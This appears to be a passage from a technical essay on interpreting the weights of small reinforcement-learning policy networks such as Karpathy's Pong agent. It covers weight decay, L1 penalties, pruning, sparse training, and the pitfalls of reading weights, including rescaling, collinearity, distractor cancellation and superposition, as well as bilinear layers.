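Reinforcement-learning researchers have mostly studied whether weight decay improves the agent's performance. Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regularization Matters in Policy Optimization*, tested L2 regularisation and five other methods with four learning algorithms on nine simulated movement tasks, using five random seeds each. They counted a method as an improvement if its average return, minus one standard deviation, exceeded both the average return without regularisation and a minimum for the task. L2 met this criterion in 19 of the 36 combinations of algorithm and task, more than any other method. It did so in two thirds of the combinations with hard tasks, but only a quarter of those with easy ones.

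In Liu and colleagues' experiments, L2 never hurt performance by a similar criterion, though they had tuned its strength. Regularising only the policy network usually worked best. An L2 term passed through Adam, which rescales gradients much as RMSProp does, gave slightly better returns than AdamW's direct decay. It would be interesting to know whether the two methods also produced different weight pictures, since L2 through Adam should do little to shrink weights with large gradients.

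Later results are mixed. *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control via End-to-End Model-Based Learning* (2025) tested four weight-decay coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.1 on a control task. Stronger decay slowed learning, and even 0.001 reduced the success rate, so the researchers turned decay off for all later experiments. They reason that overfitting isn't a central concern when training keeps supplying new data. Karpathy's program also plays new games for every update, but new data doesn't remove the starting weights, which are not a product of overfitting.

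*Measure gradients, not activations!* (2025) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run using both weight decay and a method that resets inactive neurons. The average return was 751, compared with 649 for the unmodified agent, but the standard deviations were 94 and 182, and the difference reflects both changes together.

*Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) notes that L2 regularization is uncommon in reinforcement learning because it can lower performance in the training environment, although some work suggests that it helps agents in environments they haven't seen. According to *Optimization and Regularization Under Arbitrary Objectives* (2025), results can depend heavily on the penalty's strength. A coefficient from one of these tasks may therefore work poorly on Pong.

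These comparisons measure return, success and learning speed, not how readable the weights are. Liu and colleagues also analysed the norms of the weights, but a small norm doesn't make a pattern clear, because a row of faint noise has a small norm too.

To test Karpathy's guess, a researcher could train several pairs of Pong networks, starting both networks in a pair from the same weights and using weight decay on only one. For every neuron, the researcher would measure the correlation between its starting and final weights, and the share of the squared weight that lies along the best-fitting line. If Karpathy is right, decay should lower the correlation and raise the share. The networks in each pair should also win about equally often, because otherwise a difference in skill might explain the clearer pictures.

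## Fewer input weights through sparsity and pruning

Weight decay makes unused weights small but rarely exactly zero, so the reader has to guess how small a weight can be and still matter. L1 penalties, pruning and sparse training can produce exact zeros. A picture of a neuron's weights then shows which inputs are connected to it, although it's easy to overinterpret a missing connection.

### How weights become exactly zero

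An L1 penalty adds up the absolute sizes of the weights instead of their squares. The pull of an L2 penalty fades as a weight shrinks, while the pull of an L1 penalty stays the same all the way to zero. Suppose a weight would settle at w* without any penalty, and the training loss near that point rises as ½h(w − w*)². With an L2 penalty of ½λw², the weight settles at

w = w* · h/(h + λ),

which is zero only if w* is zero. With an L1 penalty of λ|w|, it settles at

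w = sign(w*) · max(|w*| − λ/h, 0),

which is zero whenever |w*| is at most λ/h. If both penalties are just strong enough to reduce a weight of 0.08 to 0.06, L2 reduces a weight of 0.0125 to about 0.009, and L1 removes it.

Even with an L1 penalty, gradient steps rarely make a weight exactly zero. In Karpathy's program, an L1 term would shrink an unused weight to about zero, then move it back and forth across zero in steps of about 0.0001. Getting exact zeros therefore usually also requires removing weights below a cutoff. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) trained policy networks with a sparsity penalty, removed weights smaller than 1% of the largest in the same layer, and then continued training without the penalty.

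Their penalty was based on log(|w| + 1) instead of |w|. The L1 penalty is the same for two weights of 1 as for a single weight of 2. The logarithmic penalty is 1.39 for the pair and 1.10 for the single weight, so it favours a few large weights over many small ones. At the scale of Karpathy's weights, the logarithm would make little difference, because the penalty for two weights of 0.04 is only 2% higher than for one of 0.08.

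Magnitude pruning needs no penalty. The usual loop has four steps:

1. Train the network.
2. Set the smallest remaining weights permanently to zero, for example the smallest 20%.
3. Reset the surviving weights to the values they had before training, or let them keep their trained values.
4. Train again, and repeat until performance falls too far.

Removing 20% of the remaining weights each round leaves about 11% of the original weights after ten rounds. In Karpathy's network, that would be about 137,000 weights, or an average of fewer than 700 per neuron.

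The starting values can distort the result of pruning. The weight of a pixel that never changes keeps its random starting value, so whether pruning removes it depends on chance. With Karpathy's starting values, a cutoff of 0.025 would leave nearly 5% of these weights. If the starting values were a tenth as large, the same cutoff would remove all of them.

Sparse training keeps most weights at zero while the network learns. One method starts with a random selection of connections and regularly replaces the weakest ones, while another sets all but the largest weights to zero after every update.

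### Which inputs survive pruning

The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large untrained network contains a much smaller one, the "winning ticket", that can learn the task equally well on its own. Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021), in *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such tickets in reinforcement-learning agents. They used the loop above, removing 20% of the weights per round across all layers and resetting the remaining weights to their starting values.

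They trained DQN agents on a maze game and on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games with a separate input channel for each kind of object. They used PPO, a policy-gradient method, for CartPole, Acrobot (swinging up a two-link pendulum), four simulated robot tasks and several Atari games.

Pruning often removed every connection from an input, as the table shows for agents with fully connected layers.

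| Task | What pruning removed from the input |
|---|---|
| Maze | Squares that the patrolling enemies can't reach |
| Freeway (MinAtar) | Much of the channel for the slowest car, except the pixels needed to react in time |
| Space Invaders (MinAtar) | Enemy bullets more than one step away from the agent |
| Breakout (MinAtar) | The bottom row of the channels for the ball and its trail |
| CartPole | The cart's position and velocity |
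| Acrobot | The sines and cosines of both link angles |
| Walker2D (robot) | 11 of 22 inputs |
| Ant (robot) | 6 of 28 inputs |

In three of the robot tasks, agents with about 10% of their weights still learned to perform as well as unpruned agents, even though pruning had completely disconnected some inputs. In MinAtar, Freeway agents still performed well after heavy pruning, but Breakout and Space Invaders agents got steadily worse as more weights were removed.

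Some of these patterns are less informative than they look. The enemies never enter the removed maze squares, and Breakout ends when the ball reaches the bottom row, so the agent never has to act on those pixels. Anyone could find the same pixels by recording games and listing the inputs that never change before a decision. The Freeway and Space Invaders patterns are more interesting because the removed pixels change during play. Given the decline in Space Invaders, though, more distant bullets may have been somewhat useful to the agent.

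Shuffling the starting weights among the surviving connections made little difference to most fully connected agents, but shuffling the positions of those connections as well made performance fall at much lower levels of pruning. The starting weights mattered more in convolutional agents.

Another test gave ordinary, unpruned networks only the surviving inputs. In the maze, such a network learned as quickly as one with all 1,200 inputs. In CartPole, agents learned the task from the pole's angle and angular velocity alone, and in Acrobot they learned it from the two angular velocities. This is stronger evidence than the pruning itself because it shows directly that the remaining inputs are enough to learn the task.

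Vischer and colleagues explain the CartPole result by the laws of motion, which are the same whether the cart is still or moving at a constant speed. This explanation works for balancing the pole, but an episode also ends if the cart runs off its track. An agent that doesn't receive the cart's position can't correct a slow drift towards the edge, so the position might matter in longer episodes.

The loop found these minimal inputs reliably only with suitable starting weights. Common schemes give smaller starting weights to layers with more inputs. In a CartPole network with 4 inputs and 128 neurons in the first hidden layer, the input weights start nearly six times as large as those of the next layer. Pruning by a ranking across the whole network therefore tends to keep the input layer's connections, including useless ones. When the input layer's starting weights were divided by ten, the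 loop separated useful from useless inputs after a few rounds. Dividing by much more made it prune the input layer too aggressively.

Agents that learned by reinforcement tolerated less pruning than agents that learned to copy a trained expert. Vischer and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning needs more weights because the agent must also explore. A pruned weight may have been useful earlier in training, even if it was small by the end.

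### A pruned network drawn in full

After enough pruning, researchers can draw a network's whole computation as a graph instead of looking only at first-layer weights. The forum post *Sparsity and interpretability* does this for a CartPole agent trained with DQN and pruned after it reached the maximum score. In the graph, the cart's velocity has no effect on the output, yet the agent still gets the maximum score.

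This only partly agrees with the result of Vischer and colleagues, whose agents needed neither the velocity nor the position. The post reports only the velocity as unused. This difference isn't surprising, since the two projects used different learning algorithms, but it means that which inputs survive depends on the particular network as well as the task.

The post also shows that fewer weights don't always make a network easier to read. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons that classifies handwritten digits. Pruning left 539 weights, or 2% of the total, and the network still classified 90.5% of test images correctly. But the network's graph had 963 points and 1,173 lines, and the post describes it as too dense to give any insight.

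Drawing the first layer as pictures made the graph much simpler. The researchers then pruned only the later layers, which kept 95% of the weights and gave 93.5% accuracy. They found this version easier to follow overall, although it was less clear what each first-layer neuron detected. Karpathy's network has only 200 weights outside the first layer, so pruning could simplify little except the pictures.

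In the version with an unpruned first layer, the score for the digit 2 is constant. The network still recognises 2s because it picks that digit whenever the other nine scores are low enough. Similarly, in a policy network with a separate score for each action, an action whose score depends on no input could still be the right choice in some situations, and the weights for the other actions would explain why.

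Graphs work badly for convolutional networks because each kernel weight applies at every position of the image and produces many lines. In one pruned network, only 6 of the 54 first-layer weights remained, but the graph for a single output had 1,659 points. Pictures of the kernels avoid this problem because they show each weight only once.

### Adding inputs that are pure noise

In most tasks, nobody knows for certain which inputs an agent needs. Grooten, Sokar and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by adding inputs they knew were useless. In four simulated movement tasks, they made random numbers as much as 99% of the input.

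The method starts with a random 20% of the possible connections in the input layer and leaves the later layers fully connected. Every 1,000 steps, it removes the weakest 5% of the connections and adds the same number at random, each with an initial weight of zero. A new connection to a useful input should grow, while one to a noise input should stay weak and soon be removed.

HalfCheetah, a task with a two-legged running robot, has 17 real inputs. The version with 90% noise adds 153 noise inputs, and each input starts with about 51 connections to the 256 first-layer neurons. During training, the average number of connections rose for real inputs and fell for noise inputs, as expected. When the researchers shuffled the inputs in a separate experiment, the connections moved to the real inputs' new positions.

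The table gives average returns with 90% noise for agents trained with the TD3 algorithm, and the number of weights in the policy network. Humanoid is a walking task with 376 real inputs.

| Task | Policy network | Average return | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Fully connected | 817 | 1,032,448 |
| Humanoid | Sparse input layer | 4,968 | 262,400 |
| Humanoid | 95% sparse overall | 4,806 | 51,622 |
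| HalfCheetah | Fully connected | 9,453 | 110,592 |
| HalfCheetah | Sparse input layer | 11,086 | 75,776 |
| HalfCheetah | 95% sparse overall | 8,358 | 5,529 |

The fully connected agents also had weight decay, but a coefficient of 0.0002 wasn't enough to filter out the noise in Humanoid. Some of the benefit came simply from having fewer connections to noise, since agents with a random, fixed set of connections also beat the fully connected ones. But they did significantly worse than agents whose connections could move.

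Grooten and colleagues give a simplified argument for why noise connections stay weak. Suppose a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ but the correct answer is a·x₁, so that x₂ is noise. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for w₂ is

((w₁ − a)x₁ + w₂x₂) · x₂ ≈ w₂x₂²

once w₁ is close to a. The gradient has the same sign as w₂, so each update pulls w₂ towards zero. An input that is always zero, like an unused pixel in Pong, exerts no such pull.

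The argument depends on the network having nearly learned the task, and the method did much worse when the task was hard to learn. With 98% noise in HalfCheetah, agents trained with another algorithm, SAC, averaged 9,250 with sparse input layers and 6,124 without. When the noise had a mean of 4 instead of 0, the averages fell to 637 with sparse input layers and −35 without.

The fixed number of connections also limits what we can infer from the final network. The HalfCheetah input layer with 90% noise always has 8,704 connections, but the 17 real inputs can use at most 4,352 of them. At least half must go to noise inputs, an average of at least 28 each, so a connection is weak evidence that its input matters. The change in an input's number of connections since the start of training is more informative.

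Some of the 17 real inputs ended up with fewer than their original 51 connections. Grooten and colleagues conclude that the agent didn't need these inputs, but they might only have duplicated information from other inputs.

### What a missing connection shows

If a neuron's weight on an input is zero, changing that input alone can't change the neuron's sum, but other first-layer neurons may still respond to it. The input is guaranteed to have no effect on the policy only if its weight is zero for every first-layer neuron, so that its column in W₁ is all zeros.

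An input may be useful for the task even if its column is empty. With JAXAtari's dimensions, the ball in Karpathy's network is two pixels tall. If pruning removed every second row of pixels, one of the ball's two pixels would still be visible at any height. The pictures would show broken paths, but the gaps would reveal nothing about the game, since another agent might keep exactly the rows that the first one lost.

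The type of penalty affects how weight is divided between duplicate inputs. Suppose two inputs always have the same value, and a neuron needs a total weight of 0.6 on them. An L2 penalty is lowest when each weight is 0.3. An L1 penalty is 0.6 for any split into two positive weights. Soligo and colleagues' logarithmic penalty is lowest when one input gets the whole weight, but it doesn't matter which. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) warn in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that when a model is fitted to brain activity, an L1 penalty may arbitrarily select one of two equally informative measurements.

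Magnitude pruning can make a worse mistake by removing both copies of a duplicated input. If the duplicates have weights of 0.3 each and a third input has a weight of 0.4, it removes the duplicates first, although together they contribute more. Removing one does little harm, because further training can raise the other's weight to 0.6. Removing both in the same round loses their information, which is a good reason to prune in small steps.

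Pruning by weight size also ignores how much each input varies. In the invented CartPole neuron from the section on drawing weights, pruning would remove the weight on the cart's position before the weight on the pole's angle, even though the position changes the neuron's sum twice as much. If the angle were measured in degrees, its weight would be smaller and pruning would remove it first. Normalising the inputs before training largely avoids this problem.

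The same concern applies to Vischer and colleagues' CartPole agents, since the pole's angle is a small number that needs a large weight. Their follow-up training mostly resolves this concern, because if agents can learn the task from the remaining inputs alone, the other inputs are unnecessary, regardless of why the pruning loop removed them.

A strong penalty can also remove inputs that the agent needs. Soligo and colleagues trained small policy networks to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding moving obstacles. They penalised connections more heavily the farther apart the neurons were in the network diagram, and regularly moved neurons to shorten strong connections. With a strong penalty, the network split into separate parts, one for each direction of movement. It also relied more on the goal's coordinates than on the obstacles', and its success rate fell moderately. Hitting an obstacle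 ends the episode, but someone looking only at the final diagram might conclude that obstacles hardly matter.

A reader can guard against these errors by pruning several agents trained with different random seeds and counting how often each input remains. If an input is pruned from every agent and performance stays the same, the task probably doesn't require it. If one of two inputs remains in some agents and the other remains in the rest, the two probably carry the same information.

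### Networks trained to be sparse

Recent research on weight-sparse networks has focused mainly on language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code. After every update, they set all but the largest weights in each layer's weight matrices to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The same fraction would leave about six weights per neuron in Karpathy's network.

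The researchers then looked for each model's circuit, the smallest part that could do a simple task. Averaged over 20 tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. For example, nine connections were enough to decide whether a piece of text in the code should end with a single or double quotation mark. But for a given model size, setting more weights to zero made the model worse at predicting code, and sparse models are very inefficient to train.

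*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse language models have individually understandable roles, far more than in ordinary models. A first-layer weight in a Pong network is easier to interpret in one respect, because its input is a known pixel.

*Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies sparse activity in game-playing agents, not sparse weights. The agents' convolutional layers keep their random starting weights, so pictures of the first-layer kernels would show only random numbers. Only the later layers learn. In Pong, just one to three neurons are active in the first layer that learns, but each has 3,136 input weights, so three of them have about 9,400 in total.

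A small, readable circuit may also misrepresent the network it came from. Earlier experiments found that even a network with random weights can perform well on vision tasks if the right connections are selected. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a February 2026 post also narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), examines this problem in weight-sparse language models. Pruning produced circuits that did well even on a nonsense task. In other cases, neurons had different roles in the circuit than in the full model, or the circuit lacked important parts of the model's computation.

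The same caution applies to a policy network pruned after training. Its weights show how the pruned network plays, but the original may have played differently, especially if the remaining weights were reset to their initial values and retrained.

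## What the weights alone cannot show

Two networks can make the same moves even though pictures of their weights look quite different. A neuron can also have a strong weight on a pixel that is unrelated to what the neuron detects.

### Different weights, same policy

Scaling a ReLU's input by a positive constant c scales its output by c too. A neuron with weight row w and output weight u therefore contributes

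u · max(0, w·x) = (u/c) · max(0, c·w·x)

to the log-odds of UP, for every observation x and every c above zero. Doubling the row and halving the output weight is the case c = 2. Each of the 200 neurons in Karpathy's network has its own c, so one could make any of them the brightest in the picture without changing a single move. In a network with biases, c must multiply the bias too. The equation fails for tanh, which flattens out for large inputs.

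One can also split a neuron into two with the same row, as long as their output weights add up to the original neuron's output weight. An output weight of 0.4 could become 0.2 and 0.2, or 5 and −4.6. Ranking neurons by row norm times output weight would put both neurons from the second split near the top, although they have the same combined effect as the original.

The scaling equation fails for negative c, so reversing the sign of a row normally changes the policy. However, because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, reversing all the rows in a group of neurons leaves the policy unchanged if those rows, each multiplied by its output weight, sum to zero. For example, three neurons with output weights of 1 could have pre-activations a, b and −a − b. If a = 2 and b = −1, their outputs are 2, 0 and 0. After the reversal, the outputs are 0, 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, and the totals match for any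 other a and b. White and black swap in all three pictures, but the policy is the same. Trained neurons would meet this condition only by coincidence, so it is a much smaller problem than rescaling.

### Adding a constant to a row

Adding a constant k to every weight in a row changes the pre-activation by k times the sum of the pixel values. On a difference frame, this sum is the number of pixels that turned on minus the number that turned off. As long as the ball and paddles stay the same size, these numbers are equal and k has no effect. A row with weights between −0.05 and 0.05 therefore behaves the same after 0.05 is added to every weight, even though its weights then lie between 0 and 0.1 and its picture contains no black.

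The sum isn't zero when an object appears, vanishes or is partly hidden. When the ball leaves the screen after a point, its two pixels disappear, so the sum is −2. When the next ball appears, the sum is +2. With k = 0.05, the pre-activation shifts by 0.1 on each of these frames. An episode has at most about 80 such frames, and the agent's move hardly matters on them. The sum also changes when the ball overlaps a paddle and their pixels merge.

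Ordinary greyscale frames are different because their pixels don't sum to zero. If the average pixel under a four-frame kernel is 0.3, adding 0.001 to all 256 weights raises the kernel's weighted sum by 0.077. A bias could cancel this increase only if the total brightness under the kernel never changed.

The rows of weights in Karpathy's network probably average close to zero. At random initialization, a row's average is only about 0.00016 in magnitude. Plain gradient updates don't change this average, RMSProp can change it, and weight decay shrinks it, as with the alternating patterns that are absent from every input.

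It is safer to subtract each row's average before drawing or ranking the neurons. Adding 0.0125 to every weight of an untrained row raises its norm from 1 to 1.4, which moves the neuron up the ranking without affecting play. After the subtraction, white means only that a weight is above the row's average.

### Weights that cancel interference

A neuron may give an input a strong weight only to cancel something irrelevant in another input. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt et al., 2017) gives a simple example with two inputs. A signal y varies along the direction (1, 0) and a distractor ε along (1, 1), so the first input is y + ε and the second is ε. A linear model trained to recover y learns the weights (1, −1), because (y + ε) − ε = y. The second input contains no signal, but its weight is as strong as the first one's.

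The weights must give 1 when multiplied by the signal's direction and 0 when multiplied by the distractor's. The table shows how the weights change as each direction changes.

| Signal direction | Distractor direction | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, −0.5) |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, −2) |
| (1, 0.5) | (1, 1) | (2, −2) |

The direction of the weight vector depends on the distractor's direction, while the signal's direction affects only the vector's scale. We therefore can't tell what the signal looks like from the weights alone.

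Researchers had already encountered this problem in brain recordings. Haufe and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe a classifier that tells two conditions apart from two measurements. The first measurement averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other. The second averages zero in both, so it is useless on its own. But because the random variations in the two measurements are correlated, the best classifier gives the second measurement twice the weight of the first. This raises the correlation with the true condition to 0.92, from 0.83 using the first measurement alone. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights might cut the wrong part of the brain.

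They also point out that a classifier comparing activity before and after a stimulus may put a large weight on the earlier measurement, even though it contains no information about the stimulus. The same could happen in an agent that receives several frames, where a strong negative weight on an older frame may only subtract what was already on the screen.

In Pong, a paddle could cause the interference. Suppose a ball path ends at a pixel with weight 0.5 in the agent's paddle column. If the paddle moves down one row and its bottom edge enters this pixel, the neuron's sum rises by 0.5 even though the ball is somewhere else. A second weight of 0.5 eight rows higher, where the top edge leaves, would cancel this increase, but a reader could easily mistake that weight for part of another ball path.

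It is less clear how often signal-free inputs get large weights in practice. Researchers using partly simulated recordings from the surface of the brain found that, in most cases, such inputs were unlikely to have a large weight.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas also caution that the weights reflect the penalty as well as the data. When the noise on each input is independent, the weights cannot cancel it, and the smallest weights that give the right response point along the signal. Weight decay moves the weights in this direction even when there is a distractor. Suppose y and ε both have a variance of 1/3, and training minimises the squared error plus λ times the squared weights. With λ = 1/3, the best weights are (0.4, −0.2) instead of (1, −1). They look more like the signal, but the response is now 0.4y + 0.2ε, which includes some of the distractor.

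### From weights to response patterns

If y = w·x is a neuron's pre-activation, Haufe and colleagues recover its response pattern with

a = Σₓw / σ²,

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and σ² is the variance of y. Each entry of a is the covariance between one input and y, divided by the variance of y. In the two-input example with variances of 1/3, the inputs have the covariance matrix

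| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Input 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Multiplying this by (1, −1) gives (1/3, 0), and dividing by 1/3 gives (1, 0), which is the signal's direction. In Haufe and colleagues' own example, the weights (1, 2) also become (1, 0). The correction uses the covariance of the inputs, which can't be computed from the weights, so the reader has to record the agent's observations.

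An input with a weight of zero can still vary together with y, so the response pattern doesn't show what causes the neuron to fire. For example, if the opponent's paddle follows the ball, the paddle will appear in the response pattern of a ball-detecting neuron even if pruning has removed every weight on it. The pattern shows which inputs usually change along with the neuron's sum, but finding the inputs that can change the sum requires looking at the weights.

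The formula also assumes a linear neuron. A ReLU neuron's weights need to cancel interference only on inputs where it fires, and the interference may be different on those inputs. A covariance over all inputs mixes the two cases. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate a separate pattern for the inputs on which the neuron fires:

a₊ = q / (w·q), where q = E₊[xy] − E₊[x] · E[y].

E₊ is the average over inputs with a positive y, and E is the average over all inputs.

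They tested both patterns on VGG-16, a network that classifies photographs. For each neuron, they used a pattern to estimate the signal, subtracted this estimate from the input and measured how well the remainder still predicted y. In convolutional layers, the two patterns did about equally well. In fully connected layers, the linear pattern left considerable information about y in the remainder, and the ReLU pattern did best. Karpathy's first layer is fully connected, so the ReLU pattern seems the safer choice there, although VGG-16's fully connected layers receive processed features rather than raw pixels.

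In the same test, using the weights themselves as the pattern removed some of the information in VGG-16's first layer, which suggests that its kernels resemble their patterns. In later layers, the weights did little better than random directions.

Recent work still distinguishes the direction in which a model's activity changes with a concept from the direction that best detects the concept. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) train image and language models not to rely on chosen concepts. They find the first direction by subtracting the average activity without the concept from the average with it. A probe, a small classifier trained to detect the concept, may learn a different direction because that direction detects the concept more accurately. In their bird-classification task, where the background was the concept to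 avoid, the difference of averages worked better than the probes they tested, but it gives the right direction only if other factors are controlled.

Haufe and colleagues' correction is also still used for brain recordings. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it but uses only the sizes of the corrected values, because their signs can depend on class labels, regularisation and correlations between sources. For a neuron's own pre-activation, correlations between inputs can still affect the signs, but class labels can't, because w·a always equals 1.

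### Inputs that always appear together

Researchers studying the CoinRun agent estimated how much each feature raised or lowered its predicted chance of success. Some of the estimates had signs that made no sense. In one frame, the buzzsaw feature raised the prediction at one position and lowered it at the next. Their best guess was that this came from collinearity, where some inputs occur together so often that training can't separate their effects.

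They illustrate this with coins and long walls, which both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the predicted chance of success should rise by 2% when the end comes into view. The agent could add 1% for coins and 1% for long walls, or add 3% for coins and subtract 1% for long walls. Both versions total 2%, but someone reading the second would conclude that long walls are a bad sign. The two versions agree only while coins and long walls appear together. If a coin appeared without a long wall, the first would add 1% and the second 3%. Rescaling a neuron, by contrast, leaves the policy the same on every input.

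When two inputs to a linear model always have the same value, the starting weights can decide which set of equivalent weights training reaches. Both weights get identical updates, so if they start at 2 and −2 and have to add up to 2, they end at 3 and −1. Weight decay would favour an even split, with each weight at 1.

Fel and colleagues note that a training objective generally has many solutions that score equally well but rely on different concepts. More training on the same kind of data therefore wouldn't settle which concepts a network relies on.

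### Several features in one neuron

A first-layer neuron can respond to more than one ball path. In a network with one hidden layer, the neuron has only one output weight, so it pushes the agent in the same direction on every path it responds to. Other neurons have to correct it where that direction is wrong. In this invented example, both neurons fire at 1.0 on the paths they respond to.

| | Output weight | Push on path A | Push on path B |
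|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1, responds to A and B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Neuron 2, responds to B | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Total | | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The network makes DOWN more likely for path B, although someone who looked only at neuron 1 would conclude that the agent moves up. Neuron 1 is involved in detecting two features, and the response to path B is spread over two neurons.

Superposition is the idea that networks use this kind of sharing to represent more features than they have neurons. For example, two numbers can hold three features if each feature has its own direction: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the two numbers by that feature's direction and sets negative results to zero. If one feature is present, it reads 1 and the other two read 0. If two are present, each reads only 0.5. The scheme therefore works best when features rarely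 occur together. In Pong, the ball is never in two positions at once, so neurons can share ball positions with little interference.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat superposition as a basic difficulty in interpreting image networks. One response is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the neurons' activity using a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Zhou and colleagues call the method promising but say its use in vision models has been limited.

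Interpreting a unit from images instead of weights introduces other biases. If researchers collect every image that activates the unit above some cutoff, many of the images will barely pass it, and a slightly different cutoff can change what the unit appears to represent. Images optimised to activate the unit can look unlike anything the network normally receives.

The evidence from small policy networks is mixed and mostly concerns later layers. In CoinRun, the readable features in the third convolutional layer nearly coincided with single channels, which suggests there was little sharing of channels between features. But an edit meant to blind the agent to buzzsaws worked only partly, evidently because the agent had other ways to detect them. The edit raised the share of levels lost to buzzsaws from 0.4% to 12.8%, compared with 32.2% when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible.

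In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) found a feature that looked more spread out. They trained probes to tell whether a maze-solving agent's cheese was at a particular position, using 2,000 mazes with the cheese there and 2,000 without any. They then broke a probe's weights into patterns across the channels. The strongest pattern accounted for 30% of the variance, and it took 16 to reach 90%. A probe may also use channels without any cheese signal to cancel interference, so this result doesn't prove superposition.

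First-layer weights at least show when one neuron serves several features, since both ball paths would appear in the picture of neuron 1. But no one appears to have published a count of how many first-layer neurons in a small policy network do this.

### Layers designed for reading

Part of the difficulty is that ReLU weights don't show which neurons will be on at the same time. Some researchers therefore change the architecture. A bilinear layer has no on-off switch. Each neuron has two weight rows, w and v, and multiplies their sums:

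(w·x)(v·x) = xᵀQx, where Q = ½(wvᵀ + vwᵀ).

The quadratic form xᵀQx multiplies every pair of inputs, weights each product by an entry of the matrix Q, and adds up the results. The sum of the neurons' Q matrices, each multiplied by that neuron's weight for a given output, describes how the whole layer affects that output.

Because Q is symmetric, one can break it into perpendicular directions called eigenvectors, e₁, e₂ and so on, each with a number λ called its eigenvalue:

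xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(eᵢ·x)².

Each eigenvector has one value per input, so it can be drawn like a weight row. The output depends on how closely the input matches each eigenvector. A match raises the output if that eigenvector's eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if the eigenvalue is negative.

For example, suppose a small motion detector takes as input the left pixel in the previous frame, x₁, and the right pixel in the current frame, x₂. With w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), the neuron outputs x₁x₂, which is 1 only if a dot was on the left and is now on the right. If a dot merely appears or disappears, the output is 0, even without a bias. The neuron's eigenvectors are (0.71, 0.71), with eigenvalue 0.5, and (0.71, −0.71), with eigenvalue −0.5. When the dot moves from left to right, the first eigenvector contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. When only one of the two pixels is lit, they contribute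 0.25 and −0.25, which cancel.

Doubling w and halving v leaves Q unchanged, and so does splitting a neuron in two. Without biases, two bilinear layers give the same output on every possible input exactly when their Q matrices for that output are equal, so comparing Q matrices removes the ambiguity from rescaling. Other ambiguities remain. The formula squares the match between the input and an eigenvector, so reversing the eigenvector's sign changes nothing, and white and black are interchangeable. Two different Q matrices can also give the same output on every input an agent meets, for example if the pixels always sum to zero. A strong value in an eigenvector may also be there to cancel interference.

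Pearce, Dooms and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024). For handwritten digits, the top eigenvectors showed pen strokes or whole digits, and only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were large. Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. Across training runs, the top eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical directions.

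In another test, the label depended on whether an image resembled a certain picture of a 1 or its negative. Pearce and colleagues recovered the rule from the weights alone, using one large eigenvector. Earlier researchers had worked out the rule from a different kind of network, but they needed the original data and a hint. The eigenvector method doesn't work on that earlier network, so the two results differ in architecture as well as method.

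Without regularisation, the eigenvectors were concentrated on a few outlying pixels. Adding noise to the training images made the eigenvectors look more like digits. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) likewise reports that weight decay and noisy training made features easier to interpret.

Oozeer and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning by replacing the ReLU layers in a simplified version of IMPALA, a convolutional game-playing network, with bilinear ones. In four games from ProcGen, a collection with randomly generated levels, the new agents matched or occasionally beat the ReLU agents. The agents played the easy versions of the games, but the results suggest that bilinear layers needn't reduce performance.

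In a bilinear convolutional layer, the eigenvectors are small filters that cover one patch of the image. Oozeer and colleagues looked for filters in the maze agent that contributed to the cheese probe's strongest channel pattern. The top positive filter responded most strongly to the cheese but also to other things, and the top negative filter reduced those other responses. Together they acted as a cheese detector in the network's second bilinear convolution, not its first.

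They also removed all but the strongest filters for each channel and tested the agent on 20 mazes. With one filter per channel, it solved the mazes but made some wrong moves, and with two it played as well as before. This is weak evidence about what the agent learned, because each channel multiplies just two weighted sums. Its Q therefore has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, so two filters reproduce the channel exactly. The result for the final fully connected layer is more informative, because many eigenvalues there were sizeable, yet one eigenvector per action was enough to solve nearly all the mazes.

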